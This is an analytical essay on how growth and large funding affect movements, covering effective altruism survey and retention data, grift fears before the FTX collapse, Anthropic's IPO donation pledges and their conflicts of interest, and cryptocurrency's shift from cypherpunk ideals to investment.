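Respondents who joined before 2010 rated their satisfaction with the community at 6.25 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.55 among those who joined in 2024. The overall average was 7.11, slightly lower than 7.26 in 2020, though the difference could be due to chance.

Veterans' lower satisfaction doesn't show that the movement has got worse, because nobody knows how they would have scored it in their own first year. The 2024 joiners had had less than a year to become disappointed, and few people can have joined before 2010, when effective altruism barely existed. Veterans might also be less satisfied because they stopped adapting while the community changed, as long-standing members of the beer-review sites did.

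Survivorship bias probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The unhappiest early members are likely to have left, so those who still answer should be more satisfied than early joiners as a whole. Self-selection affects every group, since people who are fed up with effective altruism are unlikely to answer a survey about it.

Of the respondents, 85.9% thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years, 9.4% gave even odds and 4.7% thought it unlikely. The answers did not differ clearly by year of joining. Respondents had to assume that the community would still exist in roughly its current form, which excludes one of the main reasons they might leave.

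A movement can have a high figure like this and still lose many members. Suppose 1,000 people joined five years ago and 400 have already left. If 86% of the remaining 600 correctly expect to stay for another three years, 516 will be left. Nearly half of the original group will have gone in eight years, even though most members expected to stay each time they were surveyed.

### How many people leave

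The best-known early figures on people leaving effective altruism come from *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie, 2018), which followed up 38 people whom Savoie had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. Sixteen of them had been about as committed as someone who gives away half their income, and nine of those still were. Of the 22 who had been about as committed as someone who gives a tenth, eight still were. The other 21 people, or 55% of the 38, had become noticeably less involved. Most of those he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic, which is a reason to be careful with the 85.9%.

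Savoie did not count people who had switched causes. He later estimated that about three-quarters of those who had left the most committed group were now at the lower level, so perhaps only two of the original 16 had dropped out completely.

Savoie called all of this "value drift", and a commenter objected that someone who moves to a city with no other effective altruists may do less while caring just as much. The commenter had recently had a baby, and other effective altruists kept assuming that she no longer wanted to do anything important. Nobody assumed this about the baby's father, who was also an effective altruist. Because people in the movement often heard about jobs and projects informally, she thought the assumption might become self-fulfilling. Savoie agreed that a change in values is different from a change in what someone does, but he had used one term for both because he expected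 the first to lead to the second. The commenter thought people usually start doing less and then come to care less.

Staying in the movement is equally weak evidence that someone's values are unchanged. An opportunist with a good job at an effective altruist organisation would count as retained by any measure, while someone who stopped attending events but still gave a fifth of their income to malaria charities might count as lost.

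In 2020 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed six estimates. To avoid arguing about values, he counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on anything it considered high-impact. The table compares some of his figures with Savoie's.

| Group | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 contacts at roughly the level of giving half their income | 5 years | 44% became less involved |
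| 22 contacts at roughly the level of giving a tenth | 5 years | 64% became less involved |
| 69 people at a CEA retreat in 2014 | 6 years | 14% dropped out |
| The 24 speakers at that retreat | 6 years | 4% dropped out |
| About 1,500 people who took the 2014 EA Survey | 4 years | About 40% seemed to have gone |

The last row is the roughest estimate. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014, which is about 60% of 1,500. The true losses could be higher, because some of the 885 may not have taken the 2014 survey, or lower, because others may have skipped the 2018 survey while remaining active.

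Todd guessed that about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected members would drop out or become less involved over five years. For people who had promised to donate but were otherwise hardly involved, he guessed 40%. He made these estimates before the movement's first major scandal, and warned that people might leave in large numbers during one. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed two years later, so his figures are now mainly of historical interest. They still suggest that a movement can lose many of its casual members while keeping almost all of its core, so a single dropout rate for the whole movement isn't very informative.

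### What grew in 2025

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sorts the people who use its programmes into tiers, from the curious to those doing work it considers high-impact. According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), every tier grew by 20–25% in 2025, far above the target of 7.5–10%, while like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%. CEA's count of active users of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, barely changed.

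| People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring effective altruism | 47,000 | 58,000 | +25% |
| Involved repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 | +25% |
| Starting to act on the ideas | 3,900 | 4,900 | +25% |
| Past participants in work CEA considers high-impact | 2,250 | 2,700 | +20% |
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
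| Read at least 20 forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

The "exploring" tier grew by 11,000, and more than four-fifths of that increase (about 9,200) came from people who viewed at least three pages of a website, although some of them also qualified in other ways. Someone who has read three web pages can't do much to dilute a movement's shared values. The increase of about 650 in EA Global attendance matters more, because CEA selects attendees and its staff report that they did not lower the admission standard.

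The year also followed a decline. A commenter on the strategy of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) listed several measures that had fallen since late 2022, including attendance at conferences and online courses. If a programme loses 10% of its participants two years in a row and then grows by 25%, it ends up only about 1% larger than it began. Unpublished data suggested to CEA staff that the movement was smaller in early 2025 than at its peak, but still larger than in 2021.

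Pledges to donate are a better sign of commitment than website visits. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that 24% more people pledged in 2025 than in 2024 to give away 10% of their income. But not everyone keeps the pledge. According to the charity's earlier figures, the share of pledgers who record any donations declines over the years and levels off at around 30%, though others may give without recording it.

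The forum's lack of growth is harder to explain. Newcomers may prefer conferences and courses, or they may have joined the forum while a similar number of veterans left. CEA could show which is true by publishing the figures by year of joining.

### The dispute over growth

The Centre for Effective Altruism paused its efforts to grow the movement in 2024 and resumed them in 2025. In *Stewardship* (2025), its chief executive, Zach Robinson, argues that if effective altruism's principles are the best available guide to improving the world, more people should use them in their careers and donations. He also argues that growth would show funders and potential members that the movement had recovered from FTX. He does not want the fastest possible growth, and lists dangers including scandals, untrustworthy recruits and a decline in how well members reason. The target for 2026 is 10–15% growth,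 with a much larger push planned from 2027.

Commenters on the strategy were sympathetic but uneasy. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought that better governance and an honest account of past mistakes would do more for the community than growth, and that bringing in many newcomers with little background knowledge might lower morale. Chris Leong saw a tension between growth and CEA's promise to put principles first. People who share the principles, rather than just an interest in one cause, are harder to find, and they are easier to teach well when they arrive slowly. Leong also said that one reason to recruit faster is that AI safety work is taking people away from the rest of the movement.

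Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied to Leong that many people would like the principles but have never heard of them. She cited a study suggesting that fewer than one in five of the students sympathetic to effective altruism at one American university were already familiar with it. If so, new members could share the principles as much as old ones do. In the growth model described earlier, if half of joiners held a value, adding 25% a year would lower the long-run share of members who hold it from 80% to 69%. If 80% of joiners held it, the share would not fall. CEA's figures don't measure how many of the people who came held the values when they arrived.

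Harri Besceli, a former CEA staff member, made a more fundamental criticism in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (May 2026). Besceli had worked on CEA's support for local groups from 2016 to 2021, and returned in 2025 to manage grants. Besceli argues that effective altruism should be an open question about how to do the most good, and that recruitment targets have turned it into a set of answers. Besceli used to decide which local organisers to fund partly by looking for group members who had gone on to promising jobs. This gave organisers a reason to steer people towards careers that CEA would recognise, whether or not those careers suited them. Besceli compares this with a university careers adviser who keeps their job only if students enter particular professions.

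The second part of Besceli's argument is that people who hold the principles but reject common assumptions in the movement, such as its preference for putting numbers on things, tend to feel out of place and drift away. Besceli thinks engagement targets speed up this selection, because organisers find it easiest to engage people who already agree.

Some of the survey results fit a combination of selective exit and biased recruitment. Highly engaged people care more about AI, and people who give AI a high priority are more satisfied with the community. But socialisation would produce the same pattern, and so would people becoming more engaged after a good argument persuaded them. To test whether members are becoming more alike, researchers would need to track how far apart members' opinions are over time. Respondents in 2024 still disagreed sharply about the long-term future, and every cause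 had some people who called it the top priority and others who would give it nothing. Respondents also tended to agree that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. Members' views are therefore far from uniform, though they could still be more uniform than they were ten years ago.

Besceli also claims that experienced members have withdrawn. The long-standing effective altruists Besceli knows don't belong to local groups, few are active on the forum, and many describe themselves only as "EA-adjacent". The low satisfaction of early joiners and the flat forum figures are consistent with this, but veterans who took the survey were about as likely as newcomers to expect to stay. Arden Koehler, another long-standing member, replied that veterans she knew had left the forum and local groups but still donated, worked on important problems and discussed them with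 each other. The disagreement is partly about what counts as withdrawing. If experienced members mostly talk among themselves, they may keep their own values, but newcomers have less chance to learn from them.

McCurdy replied to Besceli that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She accepted that any measure of success can distort behaviour, but thought CEA needed measures to tell whether people were acting on the ideas at all. The philosopher Richard Chappell added that if the movement works well, a great deal of good is lost when it fails to grow. Besceli answers that one first has to check whether it does work well. CEA's growth figures can't show this, but they do contradict the claim that the movement is dying because nobody is joining.

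### How big it should be

Effective altruists have long disagreed about how large their movement should be. 80,000 Hours published anonymous interviews with people whose work its staff respected. One interviewee wanted the movement to reach "100% of everybody", while another wanted only people who were both unusually altruistic and among the top 1% in their fields.

Supporters of a very large movement mostly have donors in mind. One estimated that effective altruism was at least a thousand times too small, and imagined hundreds of millions of people with ordinary jobs giving perhaps a tenth of their income. So much money would soon exhaust the cheapest ways of saving lives, so the movement would have to take on more causes and stop telling people that what they do is "not EA". David Manheim, replying to Besceli, went further. He would like effective giving to become so normal that nobody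 needs the community or its name, so he could count it as a success if the community faded away.

In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Amy Berg (2018) argues for keeping the movement narrow. She considers three donors who care about reproductive health care. Anne gives to help very poor women abroad, Beatriz to help women in the United States, and Chuck to improve already adequate care in his own wealthy town, where his sister works for the charity. If the movement told people to promote their own values as effectively as possible, as some members wanted, it would have to approve of all three. It could object to Chuck because his money would do more good elsewhere, but the same objection applies to Beatriz and perhaps even to Anne. Berg concludes that effective altruism needs to judge everybody's giving by one standard, how much good a gift does when everyone's interests count equally.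 Without it, members would have no basis for criticising each other's choices.

Berg admits that this may make the movement less popular. Her argument limits which values the movement can accept, but any number of people could join if they accepted the standard. She and the supporters of a mass movement therefore disagree mainly about whether someone who gives more effectively within a favourite cause should count as a member or only as an ally.

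The right size for a movement concerned with AI risk may depend on how soon AI becomes dangerous. One person in the 80,000 Hours interviews argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, the movement has no time to educate the public. If it is further off, they thought effective altruism should become a mass movement, because movements that don't pass on their ideas and skills to younger people die out. They also worried that it would be dishonest for leaders who privately expect the world to change beyond recognition within ten years to recruit the public with cheerful talk about donating to charity.

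### A better study

The most useful study would begin before people join. Researchers could ask everyone who applies for an introductory course what they value, before they have met many other effective altruists. This would show what share of joiners hold the movement's values when they arrive, which CEA's counts leave out. Researchers would then need to keep following everyone, including those who leave. Todd proposed something similar in 2020. He suggested choosing a sample in advance, recording whatever might predict dropout, and trying hard to find everyone five years later.

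The researchers should record people's values, actions and ties to the community separately, so that they don't count a parent who has stopped attending meetings as someone who has stopped caring. Where possible, they should watch what people do as well as ask what they think. For instance, they could test impartiality by giving participants real money to divide between a local charity and a distant one that would do more good with it.

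Besceli's claim about targets needs a different test. CEA could fund some local groups according to how many members change careers and others according to how well members understand arguments they disagree with, assigning the targets by lottery. A few years later, evaluators who don't know each group's target could compare members' beliefs, their jobs and how many dissenters have stayed.

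## Effective altruism and large money, 2021 to 2026

In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism worked from a badly lit basement under an Oxford estate agent. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled in May 2022 that about a dozen people worked there, on starting salaries of £15,000, and ate cheap baguettes and hummus every day. By then, the movement's donors were worth tens of billions of dollars. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had about $14 billion to give. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated $24 billion and intended to donate nearly all of it. His new Future Fund aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year.

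Small perks such as free food had given people no reason to fake an interest in effective altruism, but in the spring of 2022, members began to worry that people were faking it for the money.

### The warnings of spring 2022

Many of the warnings appear in a list that jenn (2025) compiled in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. The most alarming was "The Vultures Are Circling", which CitizenTen posted in April. CitizenTen had seen people online boast that they got grants by pretending to care about a cause, and had heard of chat groups devoted to gaming the applications. One programme was offering unconditional $50,000 scholarships. But CitizenTen thought that sincere members still far outnumbered people building their CVs, and did not want funders to become stricter or test people's loyalty to the movement's views. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen admitted to having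 only hearsay and anecdotes.

Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, worried more about honest people fooling themselves. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism, then learns that organisations will pay students to run a group and cover their flights to conferences. That student has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but went along with it for the money. He had also heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, whether to pretend to be effective altruists to get a free trip. Still, he thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile.

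Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours commented that frugality used to be a "hard-to-fake signal of altruism" but no longer worked as one. Frugality had served roughly the same purpose as a strict church's demands in Iannaccone's theory. Todd didn't entirely regret the loss, because frugality had also put off people with children or from poor families. Another commenter, who hired staff, said more candidates asked why the pay was so low for such important work than why it was so high.

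In May, MacAskill published his own list of dangers. Extravagance might repel morally serious people, and grant recipients might come to believe whatever their funders believed. Rejected applicants might grow resentful, mediocre projects might continue because money was easy to get, and some projects might do active harm. He asked whether the movement was adapting to new circumstances or undergoing value drift. But he thought the movement could avoid the worst mistakes, and that it might be more likely to err by failing to use the money ambitiously.

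Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, replied that MacAskill had missed the biggest risk, which was deception. He suggested that within five years, many of the movement's leaders might each have somebody working full time to get money, power or status out of them. He feared what economists call a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so sellers of good ones give up. He tentatively concluded that spending on this scale wasn't worth it.

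One person answered that applicants should study their funders. A health charity that spends months working out how to earn a recommendation from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, may improve as a result, because GiveWell can check how many children received a vitamin supplement. An AI policy group that studies its funder just as carefully may learn only what the funder likes to hear.

### Kuhn's argument that grift would take over

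Ben Kuhn, a software engineer, made the most pessimistic argument in May 2022. He expected money to attract grifters, people who fake an interest in a cause to profit from it. He conceded that losing half the money to them would be bearable, because the best projects may do many times more good than typical ones, but he thought that without countermeasures they would end up with nearly all of it.

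His model was the decline of large companies. Managers who care only about promotion make every decision with that goal, so they rise faster than those who care about the company's purpose and will sometimes sacrifice a promotion for it. The careerists then try to get rid of sincere colleagues, who are harder to predict and might expose them.

Careerists also control what their own bosses hear. A friend told Kuhn about a manager whom almost everyone doing the work considered incompetent. Senior people outside the manager's group signed a memo opposing the manager's promotion, but the manager was promoted at the next opportunity anyway. Sincere people find such places unpleasant and leave, which raises the careerists' share further. Small organisations avoid this for a while because their leaders can see what is going on and careerists have less to gain.

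Whether this process ends in a takeover depends on how quickly funders catch people. Suppose grifters start with 5% of the influence in a movement, and theirs grows 30% faster each year than everyone else's. They would have 42% after ten years and 91% after 20. But if funders also removed a quarter of the grifters' influence each year, the grifters' share would shrink to about 4% after ten years. In general, if grifters' influence grows by a factor *a* relative to that of sincere people, and funders remove a fraction *d* of it each year, grift spreads only when

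*a*(1 − *d*) > 1.

With *a* at 1.3, funders have to remove at least 23% a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who disagree only slightly about how well funders check grants could reach opposite conclusions about where the movement will end up.

Kuhn's critics thought the checks were good enough. One argued that saying the right things might win someone a small first grant, but that funders would want results before making another. Many committed effective altruists had been turned down, so the money can't have been that easy to get. The same critic doubted that a grifter could rise without producing good results, and thought that someone who produced them might no longer be a grifter. Another reader asked which AI safety organisations had lost funding for lack of results, and was given two names and told that other cases weren't public.

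These replies don't refute a milder version of Kuhn's argument. One reader worried less about complete frauds than about the most self-promoting of ten effective altruists gaining the most influence. Checking results doesn't prevent this, because all ten may do decent work. Self-promotion in general is also hard to object to, since a movement needs people who can win others over.

Neither side had much evidence. Several people had told Kuhn that they had heard others say the right words would get you free things. He also knew a grant recipient who admitted having a weak case by the donor's standards, although Kuhn thought the project was valuable. He could recall the community expelling one grifter. His critics could point to the Future Fund, which rejected more than 95% of applications in its open call, though a high rejection rate doesn't show that the fund chose well.

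An audit would have helped far more, because nobody knew in 2022 whether grifters were getting closer to 1% of the money or 20%. Funders could have picked 50 past grants at random, found out what the recipients did with the money, and published the results.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange couldn't pay them. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of the customers' money. FTX went bankrupt, and charities that had counted on promised grants never received them. Bankman-Fried got 25 years in prison for fraud, as Pollard (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

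Money can't have attracted Bankman-Fried to the movement, because the movement had hardly any when he joined. He was a student when he met MacAskill, about ten years before FTX collapsed, and took up earning to give. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and founded Alameda with other effective altruists, and in 2019 he started FTX. He may have been insincere from early on, money and power may have changed him, or he may have thought that the good he could do justified the fraud. In any case, he was a long-standing member by 2022, so stricter screening of newcomers would have come years too late.

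He would probably have passed it anyway. In the same essay that listed the dangers of money, MacAskill praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), Bankman-Fried was also spending money on private jets and a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas. Driving an ordinary car is a sacrifice for someone who badly wants a better one, but a billionaire gives up very little by driving one in public.

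Kuhn had worried about people who come to take a movement's money. Bankman-Fried brought money in and got a good reputation and idealistic staff in return. FTX is therefore poor evidence that bad newcomers ruin movements, and much better evidence that a movement can fail to check a trusted insider who is also its donor.

Kuhn was right, though, that it would be hard to get bad news through. Many of Alameda's early staff quit in 2018 after falling out with Bankman-Fried over how he ran it, and some reportedly warned leaders of the movement about him. About six months before the collapse, Abraham Rowe, who works in the movement, drafted a post criticising the movement's support for Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist whose run for Congress Bankman-Fried backed lavishly, but he never published it. A commenter on jenn's post who had spoken to Bankman-Fried was reluctant to insult him even after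 the crash, in case he became powerful again. Sincere people, as well as grifters, can keep quiet about a donor they depend on or hope to depend on.

The collapse also ended any test of Kuhn's prediction. The Future Fund had existed for less than a year, while the process he predicted might take a decade. The fund had awarded only about $150–200 million, by one commenter's estimate, and some of its largest recipients were bioscience firms with no clear connection to effective altruism.

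The aftermath of FTX's collapse did not clearly show who had come for the money, because the scandal gave sincere people as well as opportunists a reason to leave. The EA Survey lost many respondents between 2022 and 2024. If Iannaccone is right, opportunists should have left first, but Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, thinks shame made many effective altruists retreat from the movement and stop answering its critics. Some perks also outlasted FTX. In early 2024 the blogger Ozy, whom jenn quotes, complained that effective altruism still offered travel, adventure, famous acquaintances and the prestige of saving the world.

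### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff have promised to give away large amounts of stock. The table restates figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) at the offer price of $83 a share. The amounts for staff pledges and the company's match are estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

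| Source of the money | Value at $83 a share | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has given no timetable for spending it |
| Shares that staff have pledged | $20 billion | Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The company's match of staff pledges | $46 billion | Some may sit for years in funds with no deadline for paying out |
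| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

Effective altruism has historically directed about $1 billion a year, according to *Preparing for a Flush Future* (Anschell, 2026). If a tenth of the staff pledges and the match went to causes the movement favours, those causes would receive $6.6 billion. Nobody knows what the real proportion will be. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic employs thousands of people, and two of its founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

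Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also reportedly concerned that AI workers put money before the mission, and the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). However, a candidate who came for the money can easily guess the right answer.

Giving shares away is more informative because it is expensive. About half the staff take part in the donation programme. Anthropic matches gifts three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch's estimate of the match is about 2.3 times its estimate of the pledges, which would mean that longer-serving staff pledged roughly two-thirds of the stock. They are likely to own more stock, and the better match gives them a stronger reason to pledge it, though they may also care more about giving.

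The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is harder to interpret. If that 80% is worth $112 billion, they would keep $28 billion, or about $4 billion each on average. Giving away that much is very generous by the standards of billionaires, but it doesn't reveal much about what they would do if their principles required them to go without. In its filing for the share sale, the company describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend.

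### Falling standards, or only different views

Abraham Rowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) gives the kind of warning that stayed in draft in 2022. Rowe recalled that getting a project funded in the FTX era "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". By May 2026, some of the same feelings had returned. Rowe met strangers who seemed to want introductions to Rowe's richer and more powerful friends, and knew many people who spent more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than doing good themselves. Rowe was leaving a job to start a charity with a narrow purpose, but felt constant pressure to move to San Francisco instead and take highly paid work with no clear benefit to the world.

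In Rowe's account, only the strangers are opportunistic joiners. The rest is about established members, including Rowe, who was troubled to find the well-paid jobs appealing at all. This is closer to value drift than to dilution, and keeping newcomers out wouldn't fix it. Rowe did not see massive corruption, and acknowledged that the community might have become less pleasant for Rowe without becoming less rigorous.

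In the comments, James Özden thought that more organisations and individuals were "cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to improve their chances of funding. Another commenter doubted that money was so easy to get, because jobs in the movement attract something like 30 to 300 applicants each and probably thousands of well-qualified people have failed to get one. Both could be right, because a movement can reject most sincere applicants and still hire some insincere ones.

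The most useful exchange was about whether money corrupts people who start out sincere. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, thought effective altruists gave too little weight to conflicts of interest. His main example was that Anthropic's leaders had weakened its safety commitments. Ben West replied that he knew of few convincing cases, and that most of the people cited seemed to have held unusual views or wanted to make a profit from the start. He had recently talked to someone whose main lesson from a safety fellowship was that they didn't worry about existential risk the way the other participants did. If that person went on to build more powerful models, outsiders might think a company had corrupted a safety researcher, even though the person had never shared the fellowship's main concern.

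A commenter called calebp argued that thoughtful people who had been corrupted would have thoughtful reasons for what they did, so West was asking for evidence that would rarely exist even if corruption were common. West partly agreed, but thought the argument singled out one explanation without good reason. The people he knew who regretted their work on making AI more powerful usually said they had known they disagreed with their leaders but had thought leaving would be worse.

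Calebp's point explains why a lack of clear examples is only weak evidence that money is harmless, but it isn't evidence of harm. Better evidence would come from records made before the money arrived. If staff wrote down now which events would persuade them that their company should stop, outsiders could later check whether they kept to what they wrote. Researchers could also compare people who have sold or given away their shares with similar people who still own them.

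Money can change who belongs to a movement without corrupting anyone. A commenter on Reardon's essay, who works on problems other than AI, still wanted to do as much good as possible but had less and less reason to take part in the movement, because conferences offered fewer useful conversations and relevant grants seemed scarcer. Another person replied with a list of growing funds for global health and animals, and the commenter conceded having overstated the shortage. But even if funding for other causes is growing, the people who work on them may drift away when most of the status and most of the other members are in AI. A survey of the remaining members would then show more agreement about AI because people focused on other causes had left.

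Reardon welcomes the new money and expects effective altruism to recover its ambition, but he worries that well-paid, narrowly defined research jobs have attracted people who can't explain the central concern about AI very well. He wants the movement to teach newcomers the whole argument, starting from its moral foundations. Anschell, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving and helps run a university group, plans to tell students that far more jobs may exist by the time they graduate. A similar appeal did no harm in the Zambian experiment because the panels chose well. Anschell also recommends that organisations spend more on vetting and on policies for conflicts of interest.

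### How this wave differs from FTX's

Anthropic sells a real product, and its staff earned their shares legally. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody could claw back money the staff had already donated, unlike some FTX grants, which were clawed back.

There are also many new donors, so no single person's disgrace would end the funding, and a grifter can't get rich by winning over one billionaire. The head of an animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But engineers with demanding jobs have little time to investigate charities. If most of them follow the advice of Coefficient Giving or a few similar organisations, a handful of advisers will decide where the money goes, and ambitious applicants will know to focus on impressing them.

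FTX advertised its connection to effective altruism, whereas Anthropic, as Reardon complains, is evasive about its own. People may therefore profit less from calling themselves effective altruists than they did in 2022, and more from professing concern about AI safety. Opportunists could then join the AI safety movement instead of effective altruism.

The most important difference is that Anthropic, unlike FTX, builds the technology that the AI risk movement exists to scrutinise. Its shareholders could lose a fortune if governments halted the development of advanced AI. A commenter on jenn's post worried about this far more than about students who fake an interest for a free trip. Charities might avoid criticising the industry without being asked, and advisers might stop recommending campaigns for a pause in case their clients objected. Groups that acted on some of the members' values could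 then run out of money even if those values had not changed.

Some donors and organisations have tried to limit the conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer found that three other well-known safety organisations had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

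Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone can't prove that, since a funder might honestly think protests don't work. Once Anthropic staff can sell their shares in 2027, researchers could compare their donations with those of people who care equally about AI risk but own no stake in an AI company. If both avoid giving to groups that want a pause, financial interest is probably not the reason. Elmore's suspicion will be much harder to dismiss if only the shareholders avoid those groups.

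## Cryptocurrency after the arrival of investors

If money can dilute a movement, it should have diluted the cryptocurrency movement, because anyone with savings could buy in, whereas newcomers to effective altruism had to win a grant or a job to get any of the money. A cryptocurrency is digital money whose users, rather than a bank, keep the record of who owns what. A few privacy activists developed the idea in the 1990s, and by early 2024 all coins together were worth about $1.7 trillion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Crypto was started to address a collapse of trust*.

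### What the founders wanted

The cypherpunks were programmers who wanted to use cryptography, the science of secret codes, to protect privacy. Eric Hughes, John Gilmore and Timothy May founded the group, whose members, according to Elon University, included cryptographers, privacy advocates and "digital anarchists". In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Hughes argued that people should be able to choose what they reveal about themselves. Someone who buys a magazine with cash doesn't have to tell the shop who they are, and Hughes wanted electronic payments to work the same way. He didn't expect governments or companies to provide this privacy, so the cypherpunks would write the software themselves and give it away.

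A programmer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin in January 2009. Banks normally prevent people from spending the same money twice. Bitcoin instead relies on thousands of computers that hold copies of a single list of payments, the blockchain, and reject any addition that breaks the rules. One rule limits the supply to 21 million bitcoins. Nakamoto wanted a currency that bankers and politicians couldn't abuse, according to *The Crypto-Currency*, a 2011 magazine article.

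Cryptocurrency's founding values were privacy, doing without trusted middlemen, and independence from states and banks. These values sometimes conflict. Bitcoin's users can check payments without a middleman only because the list of payments is public, so anyone who learns which entries are yours can see what you spent.

### How a rising price recruits people

When more people want to buy a cryptocurrency, its price goes up and everyone who already owns some gets richer, whatever the new buyers believe.

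Suppose taking part in a cryptocurrency costs $200 in time and trouble. A believer who values the cause at $300 joins, and someone indifferent to it stays away. If people then expect the currency's price to rise by half, an indifferent person with $1,000 to invest expects to make $500, and joins too. Making entry hard enough to keep this person out would first drive away a believer with only $200 to invest, who expects to gain $400 ($300 from the cause and $100 from the price).

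In most movements, opportunists compete with existing members for a limited number of jobs and grants. In cryptocurrency, existing members have a reason to welcome opportunists, because new buyers push up the price of the coins members already hold. Even sincere cypherpunks who own bitcoin get richer by recruiting people who don't care about privacy.

In an initial coin offering, a new project sells its own digital tokens to the public, often before it has built anything. Buyers spent $256 million on these sales in 2016 and $5.5 billion in 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *The problem with ICOs is that they’re called ICOs* (2018). Joi Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab, complained that good developers were working on shallow projects for quick money when they could have been improving the underlying technology. These developers were already in the field and had changed what they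 worked on, so keeping out newcomers would not have helped unless it also kept out the newcomers' money.

### Complaints from insiders

In an October 2018 interview, Timothy May said Bitcoin was far from its cypherpunk roots. According to The Next Web's *Legendary cypherpunk declares cryptocurrency is failing its creators* (2018), he complained of greed, fraud and "the biggest hype wagon I've ever seen", and of companies trying to patent ideas that people had discussed openly in the 1990s. He said the early excitement had been about getting round official controls, and that Bitcoin was meant to be more than "just another PayPal". But not all of his complaints were about newcomers, since he also blamed government regulation for turning the technology into a means of surveillance.

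Evgeny Gaevoy, who founded the trading firm Wintermute, made a similar complaint in February 2026. *Why influential Wintermute founder Evgeny Gaevoy thinks crypto has strayed* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he thought the industry now cared only about prices going up. His best example was stablecoins, which are among cryptocurrency's most popular products and are tied in value to an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar. He pointed out that an industry meant to build an alternative to the dollar is now spreading the dollar around the world. He also expected a merger with traditional finance to "cancel out the cypherpunk dream". His own firm works with "everyone", in his words, so he was partly criticising a business he profits from.

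Both men spoke after prices had fallen steeply. Fortune (2026) noted that outsiders always mock cryptocurrency during a slump, but that disgust among insiders was more unusual. This timing fits Alexander's theory that members of a movement get along while it is booming and quarrel afterwards. It also makes a rise in complaints weak evidence that standards fell, since people may have been less inclined to complain while they were getting rich.

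### What owners say and do

The Bank of Canada has surveyed bitcoin owners in most years since 2016. *Private Digital Cryptoassets as Investment* (Balutel, Engert and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share who owned bitcoin mainly as an investment rose from 39% in 2019 to 60% in 2021, while the share who owned it mainly for payments fell from 15% to 9%. Another 20% in 2021 owned it mainly out of interest in new technology, leaving about a tenth whose main reason was anonymity or distrust of banks or governments.

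The smaller share looks like dilution, but the number of people who owned bitcoin mainly for payments appears to have grown. Over the same two years, the proportion of Canadians who owned any bitcoin rose from about 5% to 13%, so the proportion who owned it mainly for payments rose from about 0.75% to 1.2%, an increase of more than half. These estimates are very rough because they rest on about 13 people in the first survey and 20 in the second. The rise in investment as the main reason for owning bitcoin is too large to be a fluke of sampling, but the fall in payments as the main reason could be one.

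Owners' knowledge of Bitcoin changed in a similar way. The share who knew little about it rose from 19% in 2018 to 40% in 2021. But the share who knew a lot also rose, from 27% in 2017 to 32% in 2021, and the number of knowledgeable owners roughly tripled. Balutel and colleagues think long-term owners were learning while the rising price attracted people who knew little.

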